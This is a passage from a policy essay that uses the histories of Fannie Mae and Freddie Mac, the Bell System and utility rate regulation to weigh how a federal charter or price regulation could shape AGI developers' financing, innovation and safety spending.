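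The companies had drawn $187.5 billion from the Treasury by 2012, and later draws brought the total to about $191 billion. In return, the Treasury received preferred shares with a 10 per cent dividend and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. The dividend came to nearly $19 billion a year, and the companies sometimes borrowed from the Treasury to pay it.

In August 2012 the Treasury and the regulator replaced the fixed dividend with a "sweep" of almost all the companies' profits. Officials said this would stop the companies from borrowing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury's dividends. Shareholders suspected that officials knew large profits were coming, and in 2013 the companies paid the Treasury about $130 billion. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the regulator had the power to agree to the sweep, but in 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million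 because the sweep had violated their reasonable expectations.

By 2019 the companies had paid the Treasury about $301 billion, roughly $110 billion more than they drew, so in cash terms taxpayers did not lose money. However, the Treasury had taken an enormous risk without being paid for it, and the companies could earn the profits behind those payments only because it continued to support them.

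Since 2019 the government has let the companies keep profits to rebuild their capital, but both are still in conservatorship. In June 2026 President Trump said he was still considering a share sale (Wolak 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to address the companies' ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus 2026) reports that the effort had collapsed by mid-November.

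Conservatorship has given the White House far more power over the companies than appointing five directors to each board did. In 2025 Bill Pulte, whom Trump had appointed as their regulator, made himself chairman of both boards. He also did something that had little to do with keeping mortgage money flowing when he referred several of the President's opponents to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. They denied the allegations.

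### Housing goals or market share?

The 1992 law also let the housing department set goals for the companies' purchases. The required share of loans to families on low and moderate incomes rose from an initial 30 per cent to 56 per cent in 2008. Critics of government housing policy blame these goals for the companies' losses, while others blame the pursuit of market share.

Peter Wallison, a member of the crisis commission, made the case against the goals in a dissent from its 2011 report. He relied on research by Edward Pinto, a former Fannie Mae executive. Pinto classified about half of all American mortgages in mid-2008 as risky and found that more than 70 per cent of those were on the books of government agencies or companies subject to government housing requirements. Wallison also quoted Fannie Mae's annual report for 2006, in which the company told investors that it had relaxed some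 lending standards to find loans that met the goals.

The commission's majority concluded that the goals had contributed only marginally. Wall Street firms had taken much of the companies' business by packaging riskier loans, and in June 2005 a Fannie Mae executive told colleagues they could either stay the course or meet "the market where the market is". Fannie Mae then bought more Alt-A loans, which often required little proof of income. These made up about a tenth of its loans but caused nearly half of its credit losses in 2008. Many did not help it meet the goals because the borrowers earned too much.

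The majority also objected to Pinto's broad definition of risk. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2 per cent of the companies' loans were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 per cent of those that Wall Street had packaged. In a 2012 paper, Federal Reserve economist Neil Bhutta tested one of the goals by comparing neighbourhoods just above and just below the income line that determined whether loans counted towards it, and found that the goal had only a small effect on lending. Wallison's supporters could reply that this method would miss a general loosening of standards on both sides of the line, but the result makes it hard to treat that goal as the main cause.

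The evidence suggests that the pursuit of market share was the larger cause. The housing goals added some bad loans and gave managers a respectable reason for buying others. The companies then had too little capital to absorb the losses and became insolvent. A chartered AI developer could face the same choice Fannie Mae faced in 2005 if less regulated rivals won customers with weaker safeguards. If the charter also set goals such as cheap access or beating China, managers could cite them to justify a hasty release.

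### OpenAI's "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could guarantee the financing of AI chips. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her as explaining that a backstop would lower the cost of financing and let a company borrow more for a given amount of equity. Fannie Mae had gained both of these advantages. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, Friar answered, "Exactly." She withdrew the remark that night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point".

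Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added the next day that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. But in an interview released on the day of Friar's remark, he had predicted that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort", as Gizmodo reported. Altman explained that he had meant catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack using AI, and not OpenAI's debts. The distinction is fair, but it points to another implicit guarantee, which can arise without a charter. If a developer with $100 billion in assets caused $1 trillion in damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

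The denials did not satisfy Senator Elizabeth Warren. Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Altman that, nine days before Friar's remark, OpenAI had asked the White House to consider loans and guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of data-centre equipment. OpenAI had also asked for a 35 per cent tax credit to cover data centres. A programme open to the whole industry would help OpenAI even without a guarantee specifically for the company.

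Much of the benefit would go to other companies. Warren's letter cites about $1.4 trillion in spending commitments by OpenAI, but reports that OpenAI itself carried comparatively little debt, while its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. Fannie Mae did its own borrowing, but here a charter that limited only the developer's debt would miss much of the risk.

### Would a chartered developer be too important to fail?

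The Blaze reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to Friar that there would be no bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would replace it. This argument is good if one developer fails through its own mistakes, but weaker in a general crash. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could replace each other in normal times, but they failed together because they held the same kind of loans. AI developers rely on many of the same investors and on the same chip designer, Nvidia.

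In November 2026 Nvidia's board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over an alleged relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. The sector lost $500 billion in value within six days, according to *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026). The board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after removing him, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 per cent that day. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a report that Trump had joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for Huang's return, and quotes the company's acknowledgement that it had relied on advice from senior officials. Some critics called the episode the industry's first bailout (*‘Too Big to Fail’?*, Common Dreams, 2026). The comparison with 2008 is loose, because no public money was reported and Nvidia has no federal charter, but the episode still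 gave investors a reason to expect help in a crisis.

A charter alone would probably not create that expectation. National banks have federal charters, and the government has let hundreds of them fail at their shareholders' expense. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had a Treasury credit line and unusual tax privileges, and the mortgage market would have nearly stopped without them. Jayapal's framework offers developers no such privileges. The danger would grow if Congress chartered one national champion, or if hospitals and the army came to depend on one company's models.

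Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to state that it will not rescue AI companies. Such a statement would do no harm, but investors ignored similar ones about Fannie Mae, and the government rescued it anyway. Limits on borrowing would be more convincing, especially if they also covered the companies that build data centres for a developer. If Congress did guarantee AI debts, it could cap the amount and charge a fee, two of the remedies Crippen mentioned for the housing companies. The cost would then appear in the budget before a crisis.

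Regulators would also find it hard to discipline an indispensable developer on safety, for the same reason that early Comptrollers hesitated to close banks. Conservatorship would make this easier, because officials could stop a dangerous training run without interrupting existing services. The charter would need to specify when the government must give up control, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are now in their nineteenth year of conservatorship.

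## The Bell System: innovation under a regulated monopoly

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was the country's largest public utility for most of the twentieth century, though it never held a federal charter. In the 1950s it controlled about 85 per cent of local telephone facilities and nearly all long-distance ones. It also owned a manufacturer, Western Electric, and a research company, Bell Laboratories. Together these businesses made up the Bell System, which employed a million people in 1974, about 1.1 per cent of American workers. There was good evidence both for supporters' claim that the monopoly produced the best industrial research in the world and for critics' claim that it kept other people's inventions off the telephone network.

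### How AT&T became a regulated monopoly

After AT&T's main patents expired in the 1890s, independent telephone companies entered the market. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that annual growth in telephone connections then rose from about 6 per cent to 20 per cent. By 1907 AT&T's market share had fallen to about half. Its bankers installed a new president, Theodore Vail, who bought independents instead of trying to outbuild them. Vail wanted one company to run one universal system and accepted price regulation in place of competition. AT&T's 1910 annual report, which Mises Wire quotes, promised better service at less cost than "any competition or government-owned monopoly" could permanently provide.

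The purchases led to an antitrust investigation, which AT&T settled in December 1913 with a letter from its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury. In the letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independents to its long-distance lines and stop buying direct competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* argues that AT&T gave up very little, and a document published by the FCC calls the deal "regulatory-capture in action". Janson and Yoo are less critical, noting that independents still had 45 per cent of the market in 1913 and that AT&T's purchases fell sharply for the next three years. They put more of the blame on Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918 and pressed companies to merge. In 1921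 Congress ended antitrust review of telephone mergers.

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC to regulate interstate telephone service. Most states already had commissions that set local rates. The act required carriers to serve customers on reasonable request, charge just and reasonable rates and get permission before building new lines. It did not name AT&T as the only supplier, but regulators rarely let anyone compete with it. In return, AT&T accepted price regulation and a duty to extend service. Regulators used long-distance charges to keep local bills low.

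The system largely fulfilled that mission. The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 35 per cent in 1920 to about 90 per cent in 1970. However, *Universal Service in Telephone History* (Mueller, 1994) questions the usual belief that regulated monopoly and subsidies were responsible. The share hardly changed between 1920 and 1940, partly because of the Depression. Most of the growth came with post-war prosperity, when Americans also bought refrigerators and televisions from competing companies.

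### Why a monopoly could pay for Bell Labs

AT&T and Western Electric set up Bell Labs in 1925. The local Bell companies paid AT&T a small percentage of their revenue for research and other services, and Western Electric paid to develop equipment it would manufacture. Regulators generally let the local companies count these payments as operating costs, so telephone bills funded much of the research. Between 1966 and 1982 the Bell System spent a steady 2 to 3 per cent of its revenue on research and development.

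At 2 per cent, a customer with a $10 monthly bill paid 20 cents for research. In a competitive market, a company that did no research could have charged $9.80 and copied the useful results later, but Bell's customers had no competitor to switch to. The Bell System also made and operated almost every part of the network, so it was likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery, and Western Electric had a guaranteed buyer for the resulting product.

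By 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people, a third of them scientists and engineers. Its staff invented the transistor in 1947, the solar cell in 1954 and the Unix operating system in 1969. Claude Shannon published the founding paper of information theory in 1948 while working there. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) count nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the main prize in computer science, for work at the laboratories.

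Some of this research took many years to reach practical use. Bell's managers had hoped that semiconductors would replace the tubes and relays in telephone exchanges, but the first large electronic exchange did not open until 1965. Its engineers designed it to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. AT&T expected to own such equipment for decades and was responsible for the whole network, so it had a strong reason to make it reliable.

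The monopoly was probably not essential to every Bell invention. Two physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a device much like the transistor in 1948. But few companies facing competition could have supported so many scientists in so many fields for so long.

### Keeping outside inventions off the network

AT&T's published terms of service banned customers from attaching anything to its equipment that AT&T had not supplied. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and the commission ruled for AT&T in 1955. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956, noting that a caller could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

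The Carterfone was a cradle that connected a telephone call to a two-way radio, so that an office could talk to someone in an oil field. Thomas Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966, although AT&T warned customers not to use them. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on attachments. AT&T then required customers who plugged in other companies' equipment to rent a protective device from the telephone company.

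AT&T argued that faulty equipment could disrupt the network or injure repair workers. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed in 1970 that the danger was real, but concluded that technical standards and certification could also control it. The FCC adopted that approach, and from the late 1970s customers could plug in any registered device. Answering machines, fax machines and modems soon became ordinary purchases.

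AT&T was also slow to use some inventions available to it. Independent telephone companies installed automatic switches in the 1890s, while AT&T relied on human operators until the 1920s. In 1934 a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine, but managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded. The long delay before mobile telephones is weaker evidence against AT&T, because the FCC took many years to assign enough radio frequencies. Bell Labs proposed a cellular network in 1947, and commercial service began in the United States in 1983.

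The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why a monopolist may delay a new product. Suppose the product would earn $10 million a year but replace the monopolist's older one, which earns $8 million. A newcomer would gain $10 million by launching it, while the monopolist would gain only $2 million. Watzinger and Schnitzer think the answering machine fits this explanation.

Regulation also helped AT&T resist antitrust law. When the government sued in 1974, AT&T argued that its conduct was a matter for the FCC, not an antitrust court. The court rejected the argument, but settling the issue took several years. Yet two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T later testified that the commission had never been capable of controlling the company.

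### Opening Bell's patents in 1956

An earlier antitrust suit, filed in 1949, sought to split Western Electric into three companies independent of AT&T. The Defense Department lobbied to keep the Bell System intact because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. The Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and the settlement resembled AT&T's proposal. An AGI developer that the military depended on might expect similar protection.

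The settlement, a court-enforced agreement known as the 1956 consent decree, left the monopoly in place. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses the decree to test whether Bell's control of its patents had held back other inventors.

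"How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation: Bell Labs and the 1956 Consent Decree" measures follow-on invention by citations, since a new patent must cite the earlier ones on which it builds. It compares 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other companies, matched by publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. Other companies cited the two groups at very similar rates until 1954, the year AT&T proposed compulsory licensing. From 1955 to 1960 they cited each Bell patent an average of about 0.135 times a year, 17 per cent more than the 0.115 predicted from the matched patents.

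Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and other companies by 6 per cent. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents showed no increase, so a general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the rise. Opening the patents therefore seems to have helped inventors who had been unable to bargain with Bell.

Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications equipment. A start-up could now use Bell's patents to build a telephone, but the local Bell companies would not buy it or connect it to the network. In other industries, companies could use Bell's patents and sell to customers Bell did not control. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that patent licensing had little effect where Bell could still shut competitors out. Their conclusion assumes that free patents would otherwise have been about as useful in telecommunications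 as elsewhere.

Bell did not cut its research budget after the decree, though it shifted more of its work to telecommunications. Its regulated income was secure, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents. Watzinger and colleagues warn that other companies might react differently. The study also measures only what happened to inventions Bell had already made, so it cannot show whether competing companies would have made them, or how much research a company would do if it expected the government to give away the results.

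Bell's handling of the transistor shows that giving others access to a technology can involve teaching as well as licensing. In 1952, with the antitrust suit pending, Bell invited representatives of 40 companies to a nine-day course that included a factory visit, and 30 companies then bought licences. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger) finds that the technology spread much faster after the licensing and teaching began. Later cuts in royalties had no further effect.

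### Innovation after the 1984 break-up

The government's 1974 suit accused AT&T of using its local networks to exclude rival equipment makers and long-distance companies. AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local companies two years later. They became seven regional companies, which had to give every long-distance carrier equal access and could not manufacture equipment. The Bell companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 per cent in 1986.

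Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting by American inventors in 232 technology groups where Bell had been active and in 6,144 related groups where it had not. The two sets followed similar trends until 1982. From then until 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19 per cent higher than expected from the comparison groups, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 31 per cent, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

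Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase in patents, and those that already held patents accounted for 63 per cent of it. Inventors also tried a wider range of technical approaches. Telecommunications companies increased research spending from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, which suggests that they were not just protecting more of their ideas. Excluding software and data patents, whose legal treatment had recently changed, the estimated increase in patents is still 16 per cent.

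To estimate the effect on Bell itself, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a "synthetic Bell", a weighted average of other companies whose patenting had previously followed Bell's. AT&T and its former subsidiaries filed 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison predicted, a fall of 24 per cent. In a separate comparison, however, their number of highly cited patents exceeded expectations by about 16 a year. The 24 per cent figure may be too high. IBM makes up almost half of the synthetic Bell, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day AT&T settled, which may have freed IBM to patent more.

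The total increase may also be overstated if companies moved researchers into telecommunications from the fields used for comparison. A larger problem is that the study ends in 1990, and basic research can take decades to prove useful. Bell Labs continued to do important work after the break-up, including Yann LeCun's early research on neural networks, but it later shrank. In 2008 its owner, by then the French-American company Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics research. Patents filed before 1990 cannot show how much science lost from that withdrawal, or how much of the lab's decline the break-up caused.

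The two studies are good evidence that by the 1950s the monopoly was holding back outside inventors, and that ending it increased innovation in the 1980s. They do not show that competition would have produced Bell Labs' earlier discoveries. The country quite possibly gained both from having the monopoly when the transistor was invented and from ending it later.

### A Bell Labs for AI safety

A secure AI monopoly could fund long-term safety research in much the same way. It could support a team for ten years without expecting a product, or test a model for six months without losing customers to a faster rival. A regulator could let it recover the cost of both through its prices.

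But Bell had a commercial reason to make its network reliable, because its customers suffered when calls failed. Monopoly profits would give an AI developer no such reason to protect people who are not its customers, so the regulator would still have to require safety work. The regulator could also fund a shared safety laboratory through a levy on several competing developers, without creating a monopoly.

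A monopolist might also suppress useful safety ideas. It could hide a testing method that exposed faults in its main product, as AT&T hid the answering machine, or cite security to keep outside researchers away from its models. Some of its security concerns would be genuine, as some of AT&T's were. The FCC responded to AT&T's concerns in the 1970s with independent standards and certification, which suggests that a regulator should assess such claims itself and give qualified outsiders access when it can do so safely.

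An AGI developer would lack several of the conditions that made Bell Labs possible. Telephone service changed slowly enough for AT&T to plan equipment over decades, whereas developers replace their main models within months. AT&T's customers also could not switch to another telephone company. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, with competitors and open models reducing profit margins. A developer in that market would have no steady surplus to spend on long-term research unless the government protected it from competition. That protection would also remove rivals who might try a different approach to safety.

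No rule forces AI developers to share their inventions as the 1956 decree forced Bell to. They keep many of their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them, so requiring free patent licences would release relatively little. Requiring them to publish model weights would release much more, but could also give anyone dangerous capabilities. A narrower duty to publish safety methods and teach other developers to use them would carry less risk, and Bell's transistor course suggests that the teaching could matter as much as permission to use the methods.

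AGI developers might resist even this narrower duty more than Bell did. The decree kept Bell out of computers and most other industries that used its patents, so Bell had little reason to fear the start-ups it was helping. An AGI developer hopes to sell to nearly every industry, and almost any company that learned from it could become a competitor.

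## Electric and gas utilities: how rate regulation affects investment and safety

State commissions still set most American electricity and gas prices through rate-of-return regulation. Private monopolies deliver about 70 per cent of the country's electricity and 95 per cent of its gas, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025). Rate-of-return regulation makes some kinds of spending more profitable than others, which would matter for an AGI developer because much of its safety budget goes to salaries.

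### How a commission sets prices

The commission first works out how much revenue the company needs each year:

required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include wages, fuel and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of an asset over its life, so customers repay a $100 million asset that lasts five years at $20 million a year. Each payment reduces the rate base, because customers have repaid that part of the investment. The allowed return pays lenders and shareholders for the money they still have invested, and the Constitution limits how low a commission can set it.

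The commission makes these decisions in a rate case, a hearing that resembles a trial. Some states hold rate cases at fixed intervals, but in many a utility can request new prices at any time and must then show that it needs them, according to the American Economic Liberties Project. The commission studies the company's spending in a test year, usually 12 months, and hears objections from customers. It can disallow spending it considers imprudent, so that shareholders have to pay for it. In the 1980s, commissions disallowed billions of dollars that utilities had spent on nuclear plants.

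Prices then generally stay fixed until the next case, which may be several years away. This delay, called regulatory lag, gives a company a reason to be efficient, because it keeps any savings from cutting its costs before then. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, notes that many commissions removed the lag for fuel after the oil shocks of the 1970s by letting utilities pass fuel costs directly to customers.

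### The Averch-Johnson effect

Averch and Johnson (1962) modelled a monopoly whose regulator limits its return on capital. The company maximises profit using two inputs, capital and labour. The regulator accepts all the capital into the rate base and adjusts prices immediately. The allowed return, *s*, is higher than the company's cost of capital, *r*, but lower than the return an unregulated monopoly could earn.

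To produce at the lowest cost, a company should adjust its inputs until the last dollar spent on capital adds as much output as the last dollar spent on labour. If *MPK* and *MPL* are the extra output from one more unit of capital and of labour, and *w* is the wage, this means:

*MPK / MPL = r / w*

The regulated company instead chooses:

*MPK / MPL = (r − a) / w*, where *a = λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)*

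Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the limit binds. If the allowed return is 9 per cent, capital costs 7 per cent and *λ* is 0.5, then *a* is 2 percentage points. The company behaves as if capital cost only 5 per cent, so it buys too much capital. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* defines "too much" as more capital per worker than the cheapest way of producing the same output needs.

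A regulated company's profit, after paying for its capital, equals the capital it owns times the difference between its allowed rate of return and its cost of capital. It can increase that profit only by owning more capital, so it has a reason to buy equipment even when hiring people would be cheaper. Averch and Johnson added that such a company might enter other regulated markets and run at a loss there, driving out more efficient rivals, because the new assets would enlarge its rate base.

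In the model, lowering the allowed return slightly makes the distortion worse, because the company earns less on each dollar of capital and can support more capital from the same revenue. The American Economic Liberties Project wants commissions to set the allowed return equal to the cost of capital, which would leave the company with nothing to gain from extra assets. The cost of capital is hard to measure for an electricity company and would be much harder to measure for an AGI developer, whose investors disagree widely about its prospects. If the return were set too low, the developer could not raise money.

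### Do utilities really buy too much capital?

Early tests of the effect had mixed results. In the mid-1970s the economists Léon Courville, Robert Spann and Craig Petersen each found signs of it at American power plants, but William Boyes found none. McKay (1978) pointed out that researchers first had to reconcile the simple model with a complicated industry. One difficulty was that commissions did not enforce the limit on returns continuously. The economist Paul Joskow argued in 1974 that commissions let utilities earn almost any return as long as prices were not rising.

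*Rate of return regulation revisited*, a more recent study by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, supports the effect. It uses a large database of rate cases and finds that utilities have 2 to 4 per cent more capital when their return on equity is one percentage point higher. Utilities also time their cases to their advantage, so allowed returns rise quickly when the cost of capital goes up and fall slowly when it goes down.

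Cicala studied what happened when some states ended this kind of regulation for power stations in the late 1990s and made utilities give up their plants. He compared 87 of the coal plants with similar nearby plants whose regulation did not change. Federal rules required coal plants to reduce sulphur pollution, and plants could do this by installing a scrubber or switching to coal with less sulphur. A scrubber is an expensive filter that regulated companies could add to their rate base. Up to six years after the change, only 3 of about 200 deregulated generating units had installed one. At the end of the study, deregulated units were still about half as likely as regulated units to have a scrubber. This fits the Averch-Johnson prediction, though Cicala notes that local coal companies also wanted regulated plants to install scrubbers and keep buying their high-sulphur coal.

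Cicala's best-known result concerns the effort utilities put into buying fuel rather than their capital spending. Deregulated plants paid about 12 per cent less for coal than the comparison plants, but no less for natural gas. Gas has a public market price, while utilities buy coal through confidential contracts, so a commission cannot easily tell when a coal plant is overpaying. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) showed in a comment that seven plants owned by one Illinois company account for much of the coal result. Reducing the influence of such unusual plants cuts the estimated saving to between 3 and 5 per cent, which is not statistically different from zero. The Illinois company had renegotiated an expensive contract in 1992, years before deregulation. Cicala (2021) replied that those plants got market prices only after deregulation, and that plants that had been overpaying had the most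 to gain. The smaller figure seems a better guide to an ordinary plant. Han, Houde and colleagues did not dispute the finding on scrubbers.

AGI developers buy computing power in confidential deals, often from companies that have invested in them. A commission would have the same trouble judging those prices as it has with coal contracts. Rate regulation would also encourage developers to own data centres rather than rent them, because rent is an operating cost and earns no return. If the commission counted training runs as investments, developers would have a reason to train larger models than their customers needed.

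### An invented AI developer

Suppose a commission regulates a developer called Alder. Alder has $40 billion of new data centres and chips, which last five years, so depreciation is $8 billion a year. Its annual operating costs are $10 billion, including $500 million for safety staff. The commission allows a 9 per cent return on the assets, although investors would accept 7 per cent. Alder's required revenue for the first year is $10 billion + $8 billion + (0.09 × $40 billion) = $21.6 billion.

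If Alder builds another $100 million of data centres, customers repay that sum over five years. Each year they also pay 9 per cent on the outstanding balance, which comes to $27 million in total. Investors needed only $21 million, so Alder's shareholders gain $6 million.

If Alder spends $100 million more on safety staff, at best the commission raises its revenue by the same amount and its shareholders gain nothing. If Alder hires the staff between rate cases, it pays the whole cost until the next case. If the commission decides the work was unnecessary, Alder never gets the money back.

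Alder would earn far more by cutting its safety staff. If it dismissed a fifth of them just after a rate case, with the next case three years away, it would keep $100 million a year before tax, or $300 million in total. It would have to build $5 billion of extra data centres to gain as much. Alder could also rehire in time for the next test year, so that its new prices again covered a full team.

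Regulatory lag rewards every saving, and many savings are good for customers. Customers would soon complain if Alder dismissed the engineers who keep its service running, but they might never notice if it had fewer people testing models for dangerous abilities.

The commission could treat safety spending as capital, even though most of it pays salaries. Safety work would then be as profitable as a data centre. However, Alder would profit from spending more, or from relabelling ordinary work as safety work, whether or not its models became safer. It could still collect money for work it never did.

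Ring-fencing the money would solve that last problem, because Alder could spend it only on approved safety work and would have to return anything unspent to customers. California regulators have used ring-fenced accounts for some utility programmes.

| Treatment of $100 million approved for safety | Shareholders' gain if Alder spends it | Shareholders' gain if Alder does not spend it for three years |
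|---|---|---|
| Operating cost for one year | Nothing | $100 million |
| Capital, recovered over five years | $6 million | About $82 million in charges to customers |
| Ring-fenced operating cost | Nothing | Nothing |

Ring-fencing removes the reward for neglect but gives Alder no reason to do the work well, so the commission would still need experts to judge the quality of the tests. It could combine the two approaches by paying a return only on ring-fenced work that outside experts had approved.

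### Gas leaks and new pipes

*Price Regulation and Environmental Externalities* (Hausman and Muehlenbachs 2016) provides the most direct evidence that utilities prefer capital spending to maintenance. It studies private American gas distributors from 2004 to 2013. New federal safety rules took effect in 2010 and put the most pressure on companies with the leakiest networks, which made it possible to estimate how much the companies were spending to prevent leaks.

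Gas distributors spent about $0.48 on repairs for every thousand cubic feet of gas they saved, though the gas was worth $5.67 on average. An ordinary business would have kept making repairs until the next one cost as much as the gas it saved. Distributors could usually charge customers for leaked gas, so they had little reason to look for leaks. In a 2013 survey, 19 of 41 state commissions said they gave companies no incentive to reduce these losses.

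New pipes enter the rate base, the investment on which regulators let a utility earn a return. Gas utilities spent between $48 and $211 on new pipes for each thousand cubic feet of gas they kept from leaking. The benefits were worth about $35 per thousand cubic feet, including the gas itself, about $27 in avoided climate damage and at most $2.74 in reduced explosion risk.

The estimates are imprecise because companies infer leaks from the difference between the gas they buy and the gas they sell, but repair spending was clearly below the value of the gas. Hausman and Muehlenbachs do not treat the contrast as proof of the Averch-Johnson effect. New pipes may be worth more in crowded streets, where leaking gas can collect in a building, and commissions may approve them for that reason. The study has no unregulated companies for comparison, since all American gas distributors are either price-regulated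 or publicly owned.

Total spending was 13 per cent higher during rate cases. Companies may have padded their costs, or they may have asked for new prices because they expected higher costs. Total spending was also 17 per cent higher at companies that could add the cost of new pipes to bills without waiting for a rate case. Maryland's consumer advocate, David Lapp, complained of "highly profitable rate recovery mechanisms" for such work in the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Report blames utility infrastructure costs for spike* (2024).

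### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010 a gas transmission pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipe had had a defective weld since it was installed in 1956, and PG&E's records wrongly described that section as seamless. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB, made 29 safety recommendations, two of them to the state commission that regulated the company.

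An Overland Consulting audit for the commission's staff found that PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission pipes (KPBS, 2013). A second Overland audit found that PG&E had collected $50 million to improve its gas network in the decade before the San Bruno explosion but had not spent it (Claims Journal, *Audit Reveals California Utility Didn’t Spend $50M for Safety*, 2013). That money was for smaller local lines, not the kind that exploded.

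PG&E managers also had a financial reason to overlook leaks, because until 2007 they received bonuses if their crews reported fewer of them, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. After the bonuses ended, PG&E had to inspect the local network again, and the number of serious leaks that crews reported each year rose nearly tenfold.

PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more than it received. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, prepared by the consulting firm Brattle for the same investigation, compared 12 years of transmission spending with the amounts the commission had authorised. It found that PG&E had spent at least as much as authorised, and attributed the disagreement to flaws in the audit's method. Because the totals are disputed, the leak bonuses are clearer evidence of bad incentives. The totals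 also cannot show that more money would have exposed a faulty weld that was not in the company's records.

In 2015 the CPUC penalised PG&E $1.6 billion, much of it in safety work that shareholders had to fund. It had also begun to check whether the company spent its safety money as promised, and its *PG&E Spending Accountability Report* tracked the safety funds approved in the 2014 rate case. Publishing this information helps, but unlike ring-fencing, it does not return unspent money to customers.

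### Nuclear plants after price regulation

Evidence from nuclear power suggests the opposite. Starting in the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to compete on price. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several safety measures at the sold reactors with changes at the unsold ones, and found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman's summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not worsen and may have improved.

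Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the mergers that accompanied it were associated with a 10 per cent increase in nuclear reactors' operating performance, mainly because outages were shorter. They valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. The reactors' new owners had a strong reason to keep them running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour a shutdown costs its owner $960,000 a day in sales. A regulated utility, by contrast, could usually recover most of its fixed costs from customers even while a reactor was closed.

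Price regulation ended at these plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still keep an unsafe reactor closed, as it had at the TVA. Wolak and Taylor also credit an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which monitors every plant and puts strong pressure on operators to reduce risk. They warn that restructuring created new conflicts between safety and profit, so the safety rules may have to change. Hausman also notes that the reactors are ageing and some may struggle to stay profitable.

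These findings cover fairly common problems, not the risk of a meltdown. About 50 reactors running for ten years give 500 reactor-years. Even if the sales had doubled the risk of a meltdown from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 reactor-years, the expected number of meltdowns would be 0.1, too few to reveal the change. A study of AI developers would have the same difficulty, since ordinary failures might become rarer while the chance of a catastrophe rose.

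Much of the difference between the gas and nuclear results comes from who paid for poor safety, and how soon. A gas company could usually pass the cost of a leak on to its customers, while an independent reactor owner lost money from the first hour of a shutdown. An AI developer would also lose sales during an outage, but it might lose nothing for years if its model were stolen or misused. An agency with the power to suspend unsafe models could make careless developers lose money much sooner, without regulating prices.

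### Price caps and performance-based rates

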